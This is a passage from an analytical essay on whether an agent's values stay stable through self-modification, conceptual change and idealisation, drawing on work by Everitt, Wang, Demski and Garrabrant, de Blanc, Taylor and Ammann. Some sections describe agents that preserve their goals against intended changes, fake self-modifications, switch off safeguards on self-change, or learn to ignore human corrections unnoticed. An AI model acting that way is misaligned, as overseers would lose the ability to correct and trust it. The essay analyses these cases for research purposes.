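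Promises are a less violent case. Suppose the agent gains 10 points if Alice cooperates, and it offers her a reward that would cost it 3 points. Once she has cooperated, it does better by keeping the reward, and Alice can see this coming, so she refuses and the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly rewrites itself so that breaking a promise costs it 5 points, it will pay up, because losing 3 points is better than losing 5. Alice now cooperates, and the agent ends up with 7 points by its original utility function. (The figures are invented, but Miller and colleagues describe the same game.)

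However, an agent can do worse by making itself honest in everything. In another example, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers destroy the castle if they know it is weak and leave it alone if they know it is strong. If they can't tell, they only raid the fields. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If losing the castle costs 10 points and a raid costs 3, the honest agent loses 5 points on average, while an agent known to lie loses 3.

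In the oddest case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it visibly changes its utility function to make green paperclips cause it enormous harm. The enemies then make green paperclips, which raises the total number of paperclips, as the original machine intended. But the generalisation "it chooses more paperclips over fewer" no longer holds for the modified version if the extra ones are green. The original machine chose this version for the sake of paperclips, so the generalisation can fail even among chosen versions.

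How often would this happen? An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has little need to win anyone's trust. A weaker one would usually prefer to fake the change, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, and other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. Reputation can sometimes replace self-modification, too. Still, wherever agents can inspect each other, these cases put a real limit on goal preservation. (Several changes in a row can also lead much further from the original goal than any one of them, even if the agent approves of each.)

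The forest owner that turned itself into a money-loving trader is a different kind of exception, because nobody needed to see the change. A perfect optimiser could make the same trades while still caring about forests. The theorem on realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation, so it excludes this case.

### What happens when the agent is slightly imperfect

No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* uses the model of Everitt and colleagues to work out how much value four kinds of imperfect agent could lose. The loss at step t is the value the agent could still have obtained from then on, minus the value it will obtain. The paper gives worst-case bounds on this loss, and some agents' losses come within a constant factor of them.

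In the table, ε is the size of the imperfection. The examples use ε = 0.001 for the first three rows and a discount factor of 0.99, so the most an agent could lose is 100.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation: the agent's choice can fall short of the best by up to ε in total discounted value | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.001 at the first step, about 23 after another 1,000 steps, and 100 after about 1,150 |
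| Inaccurate utility function: each step's score is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate beliefs: the probability of an observation is wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 18 |
| Impatience: the agent uses γ when the correct discount factor is a higher number, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | About 42 if γ is 0.98 and γ* is 0.99 |

(In the last row, k is the number of steps over which the agent's discounting halves the weight of a score. The paper's simplified formula omits the minus sign in k, but its exact formula includes it.)

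An agent's optimisation gets worse over time only if it was imperfect to begin with. Suppose an agent adopts a successor that will lose 20 points of value a thousand steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss counts for less than 0.001 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.001 could adopt this successor and still count as almost perfectly rational. A thousand steps later, the loss counts for the full 20 points.

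A heavier discount speeds up the deterioration. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent can lose at most 10, and an error of 0.001 can grow to that size in about 88 steps.

This is not a problem for an agent that really does care less about the distant future, since it has lost at most ε as judged by its own values. It is a problem if the discount is only a convenience, for example because the agent can't compute long-range plans without it. The bounds show that near-perfect optimisation doesn't guarantee nearly stable values, so we can't infer such a guarantee from the theorem on realistic agents. They don't predict that a typical agent will do this badly.

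The other three kinds of agent optimise perfectly, but for a slightly wrong target or with slightly wrong information. They don't choose successors that look worse to them, so self-modification adds nothing to their worst-case loss. An inaccurate utility function is inaccurate only compared with what somebody else wanted the agent to value, so it isn't really an imperfection when the question is whether values are stable. Such an agent may keep its own values perfectly, including the part its designers got wrong.

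### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent could also keep its utility function but become worse at learning which actions promote it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that rewrite the way they learn. Each agent has a family of prediction rules and uses a limited number of examples to pick one. It may also enlarge the family.

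The size of a family of rules matters because a large enough family can fit any labels. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a rule to match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. In one example, the agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, a sum of powers of x up to some degree. Polynomials of degree 3 can match any labels on four points, so this family has a VC dimension of 4. Polynomials of degree 19 can match any labels on twenty points, so if the agent has only twenty examples, a perfect fit gives it no reason to trust its prediction about the twenty-first.

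Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can learn reliably if and only if all the families it could reach by following its own modification rule, combined into one, have a finite VC dimension. "Reliably" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever process generates the data. The combined family can have an infinite VC dimension even if each family's is finite. For example, polynomials of any fixed degree have a finite VC dimension, but if the agent can always add another degree, the VC dimension of the combined family is infinite.

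Each step towards this can look like an improvement, because a larger family fits the existing examples at least as well. Wang and colleagues show that an agent may keep accepting such changes forever if its utility function also includes a bonus for capacity. Without the bonus, it can still cross the boundary unless something caps the size of the family.

One proposal allows an agent to change itself only if the change passes two tests. The change must reduce errors on a separate set of examples by a margin too large to be likely due to luck, and the new family of rules the agent can learn must lie inside a fixed family of limited capacity. With high probability, each change that passes reduces the agent's true error rate by at least a chosen amount, τ. This limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best available rule has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage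 points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

The agent could switch off the rule, just as it could switch off the forest owner's refusal rule. Wang and colleagues say that the agent must be unable to alter the two tests, or must alter them only in ways that preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of ensuring this.

This is consistent with the theorem on realistic agents. The agent in Wang and colleagues' model accepts a change if it can prove that its utility will go up immediately, whereas a realistic agent considers the whole future and would take into account the later harm from learning badly. Their agent also does not change its utility function. But the result does weaken the assurance that "I value the forest" gives about later versions. A later version might value a standing forest as highly as ever but be unable to learn from new evidence that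 draining the next field is killing the oaks.

The same three researchers extended the idea in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and that gradually gives the corrections less weight. It still performs well, so an observer might not notice that corrections have stopped working. In their small study with synthetic data, competence stayed nearly the same while corrections lost their effect.

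### Why an agent may be unable to trust its successor

A realistic agent compares successors by working out what each would do, but it cannot do this for a successor much cleverer than itself, because predicting that successor's moves would require equal intelligence. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant write that the agent instead needs grounds for trusting that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without knowing exactly what it will do. People often trust themselves in this way. For example, a driver plans a route through a new city and trusts herself to handle each turn of the wheel.

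A natural way to get such grounds is through proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good by its own standard. It wants to build a successor that follows the same policy and uses an equally strong proof system, T. This leads to a problem in four steps.

1. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be good.
2. The agent knows that the successor will act only if T proves that the action is good.
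3. To get from there to the conclusion that the action really is good, the agent needs the principle "if T proves that this action is good, then it is good". It needs this for actions it can't examine in advance.
4. The agent's own proofs are also in T. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P itself.

The agent can therefore establish the principle only for actions that it could have proved good anyway, which defeats the purpose of delegating. It also can't add the principle to T for every statement and let its successor use the same enlarged system, because that system would prove "if I prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

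The agent can trust a successor with a weaker proof system if the agent's own system can prove the weaker one reliable. But if every generation does this, each has a weaker proof system than its parent, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement.

Agents that trust their future selves without a reason have a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant say that they tend to put tasks off forever. If such an agent has to press a button but can do it on any day, it can leave the job to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to get the button pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

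Some partial solutions avoid both failures, but Demski and Garrabrant say that these work only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold. These solutions are not enough for an agent that always wants the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that every way of deciding would preserve itself. For example, an agent that chooses at random from its best few options, to avoid trusting its own estimates too much, would have no special reason to build that caution into its successor.

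The Löbian obstacle is a problem for the claim that an agent could improve itself without limit and know throughout that its values would survive. It doesn't show that the agent's values will change. An agent that insists on proof may refuse to build any successor as strong as itself, and so keep its values by remaining as it is. The obstacle is still awkward for self-attribution, because "I will still value the forest" might be true of every version the agent chooses even if the agent can't prove it.

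### Do these results assume a fixed goal?

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises the more basic objection that results like these presuppose an agent already built around a fixed goal. If so, they can hardly show that agents in general will keep their goals.

The point counts against the theorem on realistic agents. A realistic agent scores every future by its present utility function, so its first version chooses actions to maximise its own utility function, u₁, over all later steps. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent performs well as measured by u₁. People, by contrast, can want very different things at fifty from what they wanted at twenty, without having resisted the change.

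The claim becomes empty if we defend it by describing goals so generously that every agent has a fixed one. Everitt and colleagues note that, when self-modification isn't possible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives full marks for following that policy and zero for anything else. By this standard, an agent that protected the wood on Mondays and tried to sell it on Tuesdays would have one unchanging goal, which is to do exactly that.

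A better reply is that the goal doesn't need to be fixed at the start, because the agent may fix it itself. Suppose the agent in the two-day example was built so that its utility function will change overnight, after which it will idle. If it can foresee this and judges by its present function, allowing the change is worth 0.98 and preventing it is worth 1.52, so the agent prevents it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about agents that are supposed to learn their utility functions. A realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning what to value. On this reply, an agent with changeable goals may end up with a fixed goal if it can foresee the changes and prevent them.

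I think this answers the charge of circularity, but only for agents that judge the future by what they want now and want things that the change would put at risk. The hedonistic agent fails the first condition, though it is a perfectly good optimiser. The second depends on what the agent wants. Suppose the two-day agent cared about having its values shaped by what it learns, as well as about the wood. Switching off the overnight process would then also sacrifice something it wants. If that concern is worth 0.6 points, leaving the process alone is worth 0.98 + 0.6 = 1.58, compared with 1.52 for switching it off, so the agent lets its values change because that is better by its present standard.

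## The view that new concepts change what an agent values

An agent that guards its utility function against every change can still learn new concepts that replace the ones it uses to describe the world. The theorem on realistic agents avoids this problem because its utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, which every version describes in the same way. But the forest owner cares about trees, and a history of camera images is only evidence about trees. A later version of the agent might have learned to describe the same land as flows of carbon and water, and have no concept of a tree.

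The word "forest" no longer matches anything in that version's picture of the world, so the version hasn't clearly kept its concern for forests. Still, it hasn't rejected them, as the agent did when it rewrote itself to care only about money. If growth in understanding always leads to this point eventually, step 3 of the argument doesn't depend on reversal switches or careless rewrites. An agent could endorse every change it made, protect its goal each time, and still produce versions to which "I value the forest" doesn't apply.

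### Values that lose their objects

Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function scores states of that model. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the new model causes an error that crashes the robot. Dai's robot can't rank anything, whereas a robot that gave coins a score of zero would be indifferent to them but could still do something else.

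LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes a stranger failure, in which designers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers know nothing about nuclear physics, and they build the AI so that it can only consider universes in which atoms are the basic ingredients. When the AI sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. The AI is still following its utility function exactly, but it ignores any diamond we could show it because ordinary diamonds consist of smaller particles.

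### De Blanc's procedure for translating a utility function

The diamond AI fails because it can't adopt better concepts. An agent that can adopt them has to carry its values over to the new ones. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) describes an ontological crisis as what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its original goal may not be well defined in the new model. He considers giving the agent a goal about its percepts, which stay the same when the model changes, but finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

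De Blanc's procedure compares two models, each with a finite number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent has a utility function U only for the old model. He looks for a map φ that assigns to each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. If φ maps a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

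To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that comes closest to matching the models state for state. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and matched states should also lead to the same sensor readings. He measures each disagreement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one of them gives a low probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. A program then adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as it can, without using the names of the states.

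De Blanc tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other cell has a utility of 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. To three significant figures, the best map from ten runs of the program was as follows.

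| New cell | Old cell it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the new right end maps to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, which preserves the agent's goal.

The result is less clear if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The same map now gives the five cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle cell is worth about half as much as the second. Nothing in the agent's goal supports that figure. In the old corridor, the second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 2 fits the first description and cell 3 fits the other. The agent never had to decide which description it cared about, and the procedure can't settle the question because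 it picks the map without considering the goal. The corridor is also symmetric, so any map that leans towards treating the middle cell as old cell 2 has a mirror image that leans towards old cell 3 and scores exactly the same.

Even the best map gives poor predictions for an agent in the middle. In the new model, an agent that moves right from there is certain to reach cell 4. If we predict through the old model, using de Blanc's figures, cell 4 gets a probability of only 36% and the right end gets 50%. Overall, though, little information is lost. An old inner cell translated into the new model and back returns to itself with a probability of about 85%, and the old ends return with certainty.

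De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models of this kind, needs a list of the states in both models, and is too slow for large ones. It also found several different maps that no small adjustment would improve. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that we might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them inside an agent's model.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

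Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that changes of ontology are one of several reasons to doubt that intelligence and values are independent. The strong orthogonality thesis, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's formulation, holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to pursue that goal. (A weaker version holds only that such an agent is possible.) At the other extreme, the diagonality thesis holds that agents' values converge as they become more intelligent. Taylor rejects both extremes in favour of her obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

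If the strong orthogonality thesis is true, an agent can become more intelligent without any pressure on its concern for the forest. If the diagonality thesis is true, there is a robust generalisation about all sufficiently intelligent versions, though it may not be about forests. Obliqueness removes both assurances, to a degree that depends on how strong the effect is, which nobody has measured. Taylor guesses that values are about 3 degrees from diagonal, and a commenter guessed 60, but Taylor admits that she doesn't know what question she is answering with her number.

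One of Taylor's arguments is that some values require intelligence. Animals whose brains are too simple for social life are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't appreciate an elegant proof. A critic objected that people often have goals they can't achieve. But a person still has to understand a goal to have it, which is enough for Taylor's point. The argument shows that an agent may gain values as it becomes more intelligent, but not that it will lose the ones it had, such as enjoyment of physical comfort.

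Her argument from the duality of belief and value is a greater threat to old values. Suppose an agent can fund one of two nature reserves. The northern one will survive only if the climate stays cool, and the southern one only if it warms. The agent puts the chance of a cool climate at 80% and values a surviving reserve at 10 in either climate, so the northern reserve scores 8 and the southern one 2. Another agent thinks the two climates are equally likely but values a surviving reserve at 16 in a cool climate and 4 in a warm one. Its scores are also 8 and 2. If everything else the second agent values varies with the climate in the same proportions, the two agents will make the same choices in every situation, even after they both see new evidence. The same observation appears on LessWrong about the diamond AI, which would behave the same way whether it gave no probability to universes built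 from quarks or considered them possible but didn't care what happened in them.

If we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its choices, it is harder to maintain that intelligence changes only the beliefs. Taylor uses this point against Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so it seems that any intelligent agent could pursue paperclips. Taylor replies that the story gives us strange beliefs instead of strange values. As we became more intelligent, we would revise our views about which aliens pay up, and perhaps about what counts as a paperclip, and so change our behaviour. The duality has less force on the layer-account, where a belief and a value can be separate mental states even if nobody can tell them apart from outside.

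Taylor also relies on logical induction, a model of a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved and revises them as it thinks for longer. Some statements are undecidable, which means that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. The reasoner's probability for such a statement could settle at almost any value consistent with its other probabilities, so more thinking doesn't bring all reasoners into agreement. But she adds that the reasoner can't keep changing its mind about an undecidable statement, since others could then make money by betting against it. If values behave like these probabilities, we should expect them to drift early on and then settle.

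Taylor's argument from ontology is the most relevant to the forest owner. Translation would be easy if a new theory agreed with the old one and only added detail. Taylor thinks that physics hasn't developed like this, and calls the change from Newtonian mechanics to relativity a "warp". She compares it to learning that a house has more rooms than you thought, and that they connect in different ways. An agent could measure how much each translation warps the old picture and choose the one that warps it least, as de Blanc's procedure in effect does. Taylor objects that rationality doesn't determine which measure to use, so picking one looks like a further preference.

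One critic replied that a goal isn't part of an agent's factual picture of the world, and that the agent can reinterpret the goal as faithfully as possible when that picture changes. This doesn't answer Taylor, because somebody still has to say what makes one interpretation more faithful than another. Dai hopes there may be a general algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other, and he considers the failure to find one so far very weak evidence that none exists. He is right about the evidence, but an agent can't count on having such an algorithm unless someone finds one. Taylor doesn't expect her own preferences to extend through many changes of ontology, though she thinks people can still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence.

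### Benson-Tilsen on new understanding

Benson-Tilsen raises similar doubts in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), based on how minds work. He suggests that values and understanding may not be cleanly separable, especially in a mind that hasn't yet settled on pursuing a fixed kind of world. One of his reasons is that a new concept changes which worlds an agent can imagine, and so what it can have preferences about. Another is that most of a mind has to take specialised understanding on trust. If part of the forest owner's mind becomes expert in soil chemistry, the rest can't fully check whether that part's advice serves the wood.

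Benson-Tilsen thinks this leads to a dilemma. If an agent fully absorbs a large amount of new understanding, its values shift. If it keeps the new understanding separate, it has something like a second agent inside it, which may come into conflict with it. But he also describes a possible way out, in which the agent keeps acting on its old values and follows recommendations from the new understanding only when their consequences have a clear meaning in the old concepts. The forest owner would then follow the chemist's advice to drain a field, but would ignore a proposal that could only be described in terms of carbon flows. This would protect the owner's values but rule out many good options, so Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether new understanding has to change an agent's values at all.

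Benson-Tilsen's argument about context doesn't depend on the dilemma. The effect of one part of a mind depends on the others, just as a piece of code behaves differently if somebody rewrites a function that it calls. An agent might keep the same goal but act very differently after changing how it makes decisions. He concludes that we can't easily understand a growing mind well enough to make predictions across a very wide range of future contexts. The parts that produce new ideas are especially hard to predict, and they also produce further parts.

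He makes an important exception for an agent that fundamentally wants X and nothing else. We can predict that it will use every new idea to pursue X, even if we have no idea what it will do next. Similarly, we know that a perfect chess program will win from any winning position, although we can't predict its moves. For such an agent, "I value X" would be a generalisation that holds however much the agent learns. But we would already have to know that the agent is of this kind, and that X still means something in its later concepts.

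Benson-Tilsen (2023) also asks what determines a mind's effects on the world. He thinks there may be no small part of the mind that determines them and stays the same while everything else changes. Without such a part, the mind would be harder to steer, but short statements about its values could still be true. Benson-Tilsen compares this to addition in a computer, which you can't locate in one place because it may involve the processor, the memory and the code. "This computer adds correctly" is still true and useful, and can stay true after an engineer replaces all three.

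### Values in the way an agent divides up possibilities

Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) gives a more detailed account of how concepts could be part of an agent's values. In the paper's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. Asking "spicy or not?" might have led her to a different lunch. Aronowitz thinks Masha still values aspects of her former life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

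Aronowitz accepts that for some artificial agents, the division merely reflects values located elsewhere. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes and picks the division of the maze that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation they require. The robot's goal then explains its division. Human divisions have other sources, including language and habit. In one experiment she cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving object changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Keeping every such division in line with one's current values would take constant effort, so it makes sense that the two diverge.

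The experiment concerns how people divide up events, so it gives only indirect evidence about what they value. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests whether past values persist in present divisions. Her case for calling the divisions part of valuing depends more on examples like Hamza, who always picks the option that helps birds most among the options he considers. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes, although he knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better. If he makes this kind of mistake consistently, Aronowitz calls him ambivalent about birds. Many people would say he cares about birds but plans badly. Her view also implies that he could become more coherent by caring less about birds, which seems an odd way to correct a failure to consider the coating.

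If she is right, an agent can change its values by redrawing its options, without changing its utility function. An agent may also rewrite its utility function but, like Masha, keep some of the old value in the questions it asks. "I value X" would then be partly true of many versions of the agent, and there would be fewer clean breaks between them.

Aronowitz limits her argument to agents with restricted computing power. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of going out, for example, is the average of the values of going out in the rain and going out in the dry, weighted by their probabilities, so dividing an option more finely never changes its value. Constantin's weighted sum breaks this rule in the soup case. A version of the agent with much more computing power might come closer to Jeffrey's ideal, and how it divides options would then affect its choices less.

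### Does the value disappear, or only its wording?

Suppose the diamond AI can revise its concepts. It discovers that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and rewrites its goal to refer to such nuclei. It still counts exactly the same things as diamond, and it would make the same choices as before in any situation it could have faced then. It has reworded its goal but kept the value. An agent can therefore replace a concept without losing what it valued, so new concepts do not always prevent an agent's values from generalising.

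We shouldn't conclude that translation usually succeeds. According to LessWrong, nobody has proposed even a candidate formula that would produce this sensible result, so we rely on our own sense of what the AI should do. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) also notes that writers on the subject typically choose cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them.

The same discovery raises the harder question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the AI can distinguish them once it knows about neutrons. It could decide that anything with six protons is carbon, or that only the ordinary kind is. If it never distinguished the two before, both translations fit its old goal equally well. An AI that adopted the first would build diamonds from carbon-14, while one that adopted the second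 would consider them fakes.

In practice the two would hardly ever disagree, because only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. Knowing that they value diamonds would tell us nearly everything we wanted to know about either of them. Other redefinitions could lead to larger disagreements. On LessWrong, carbon-14 is compared to chimpanzees. Someone who values persons, and who learns that minds have parts, has to decide how much to care about a creature with only some of those parts. Her new definition of "person" will settle how she thinks chimpanzees should be treated. An agent that could build minds to order could create as many borderline cases as it liked, so a difference that is harmless today might come to dominate its choices.

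One reply to Dai suggests a way to close such gaps. The agent already had one process that formed its old picture of the world and another that judged value from that picture. It could combine the two and keep the result as its value, whatever new concepts it acquired. The forest owner could ask of any piece of land whether its earlier self would have called it a forest. But the process that formed the old picture made mistakes. If the earlier self would have mistaken plastic trees for real ones, the combined process will value plastic trees. To correct this, the agent has to decide which of its old judgements were mistakes, which means choosing between translations again.

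We can't learn much from human experience about how large conceptual changes affect values. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example, since a believer's goals may stop making sense without God. Dai doubts this is a severe case, because the former believer still thinks in terms of herself, other people and ordinary objects. He thinks people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their everyday concepts and consulting physics only when they need it. People can comfort a friend, for example, without first working out which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts this approach would still work for minds that could copy themselves or merge.

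How well a value survives many changes depends on how each new version translates it into new concepts. If each version agrees with the one before on every case the earlier version could describe, then all of them agree with the original about its own cases, even if they settle new questions differently. But if each translation distorts the value slightly, the distortions can add up over many changes.

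A defender of step 3 therefore has to show that the translations will warp the agent's old judgements, or that the new cases will come to matter more than the old ones. Where several translations fit equally well, the agent can't use its old value to choose between them. Benson-Tilsen says that a mind in this position has to choose how to care in the new context. Before it learned any nuclear physics, the diamond AI could still have predicted that versions which translated its goal without warping it would go on making ordinary diamonds, but not what they would do with carbon-14.

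## Limiting the claim to some versions

An agent that says "I value the forest" could be talking about only some of the versions it might become. A version that sells the wood would then refute the statement only if it was one of the versions the agent meant. Similarly, a mother who says she would never hit her child isn't predicting what she would do after a brain injury, and her friends don't think she is.

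Anyone who answers the argument this way has to say which versions count. One proposal is to count the versions the agent would reach through changes it endorses. Another is to count the versions that would still be the same agent. Both have some basis in how people talk. The mother didn't choose her injury, and afterwards her friends may say that she isn't the person they knew.

### What the agent would endorse if it knew better

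An agent may endorse a change only because it has the facts wrong. Suppose the forest owner deletes its interest in fungi to save memory, without knowing that its oaks depend on the fungi around their roots. The change harms the wood even though the agent's standards were fine. An obvious fix is to count only changes that the agent would approve of if it understood them properly.

Idealising subjectivism, a philosophical theory of value, has the same structure. On this theory, something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if the agent would have a suitable attitude towards it after some process of idealisation, and it is valuable because the agent would have that attitude. The attitude might be a desire, a judgement or a commitment. The process might consist of learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, getting rid of biases or resolving contradictions.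 The "because" clause rules out views on which the idealised agent only discovers an existing value, since its attitude would then be evidence of the value without creating it.

The theory is attractive because it lets people be wrong about what is valuable to them without requiring any values outside their own attitudes. Suppose a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Or suppose a woman campaigns for a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she noticed her motive. On this theory, what is valuable to them still depends on their own attitudes, but on the ones they would have if they knew these facts rather than the ones they have now. People already reason like this when they ask themselves what they would think if they weren't so angry.

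For the forest owner, the theory would make "I value the forest" a claim about the owner's idealised self, and other versions would count only if that self approved of them. But this works only if the owner has one idealised self, or if all its possible idealised selves agree. A machine whose utility function is stored separately doesn't need idealising, because an engineer can read the function and leave it unchanged while giving the machine more knowledge. Idealisation is supposed to help with agents like us, whose desires, habits and principles conflict. For these agents, the idealising process determines what the values are, so we can't choose the process by checking that it leaves the values unchanged.

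Limiting the claim to fully informed versions may not be neutral. Suppose a certain novel turns altruists into egoists without using falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist might wonder whether her idealised self has read it. She will think it opened her eyes if she reads it, and think of it as brainwashing if she doesn't. Knowing what the novel would do to her doesn't tell her which judgement is right. The order in which she learns things may matter too, since a book can affect her differently at twenty and at forty. And a mind with all the relevant information would be vastly larger than hers. It might show her its favourite world, full of patterns it couldn't explain to her, and she could reasonably doubt that this world reflected her own values.

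She could instead choose the process by her present attitudes. But someone with conflicting desires may also have conflicting views about how to resolve them. Her present opinions about idealisation would also be the only ones not open to correction. Leaving the choice to her idealised self would be circular, since she needs a process to find out who that self is. It doesn't help much to require that the person the process produces approve of it, because someone whom a cult has brainwashed into collecting paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

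The possible idealised selves may still have some values in common. Hardly any way of reflecting would leave an ordinary person wanting to eat as many bricks as possible, so "I don't value eating bricks" is probably true of nearly all her idealised selves. The forest owner's idealised selves might all keep the ancient wood, even if they disagreed about the pine plantation, and that would be a substantive generalisation. But nobody can run these processes of reflection to check, and some people wouldn't trust the result. Joe Carlsmith sees a momentum in discussions of AI risk towards treating more and more agents, including humans, as unfit to optimise the universe hard for the values they would have on reflection.

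A subjectivist can reply that each person has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to. That may be a good way to live, but it is less useful for making predictions, because until she decides, there is no fact about which versions count, and so no fact about whether her generalisation covers them.

### Judging a change by how it happens

Another approach is to look at how a change comes about, whatever values it leads to. In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) begins by arguing that human values really do change. Her examples include Anna, who comes to care about animals and gives up meat, and Bob, who comes to value compassion as well as courage. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out other ways of misleading people.

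Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. Clara might have decided instead that white lies are acceptable, or that honesty out of duty is worth less than honesty that comes naturally. If only one outcome had been possible, it would be better to say that Clara's old value had unfolded rather than changed.

Her main argument is that no limited mind starts out with a complete picture of the world. People therefore meet situations they have never considered and have to form an attitude to them. They probably didn't already have a hidden attitude to every one, because that would have required concepts for things they had never come across. The diamond AI was in the same position when it discovered carbon-14.

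An opponent could say that only shallow values change and that deeper ones stay fixed. If I want a yellow box because I think there are chocolates in it, I will lose interest when I find out that it is empty, but I will still want chocolates. Perhaps Garry, who learns to love poetry, has likewise found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann objects that we can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, so we learn nothing from the explanation. She is right about Garry, because knowing that he wants pleasure doesn't help us predict whether he will take up jazz. But if I want chocolates, I will want a red box when I learn that somebody has moved them there, and that prediction could turn out to be false. A deeper value is a good explanation when it leads to predictions that could fail, and a robust generalisation has to pass the same test.

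In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. She judges the process of change by how far the person directs it and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it while it is happening.

Suppose three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site starts recommending it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, though they end up with the same taste. Finley's is somewhere in between, because the site's owners care more about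 profit than about broadening users' tastes, and the videos may be hard to stop watching.

The test has drawbacks. Some worthwhile changes may be unsafe to stop halfway through, and Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. A freely chosen change can also have effects that the person didn't choose, as when a patient decides to take an antidepressant and has a reaction that nobody foresaw.

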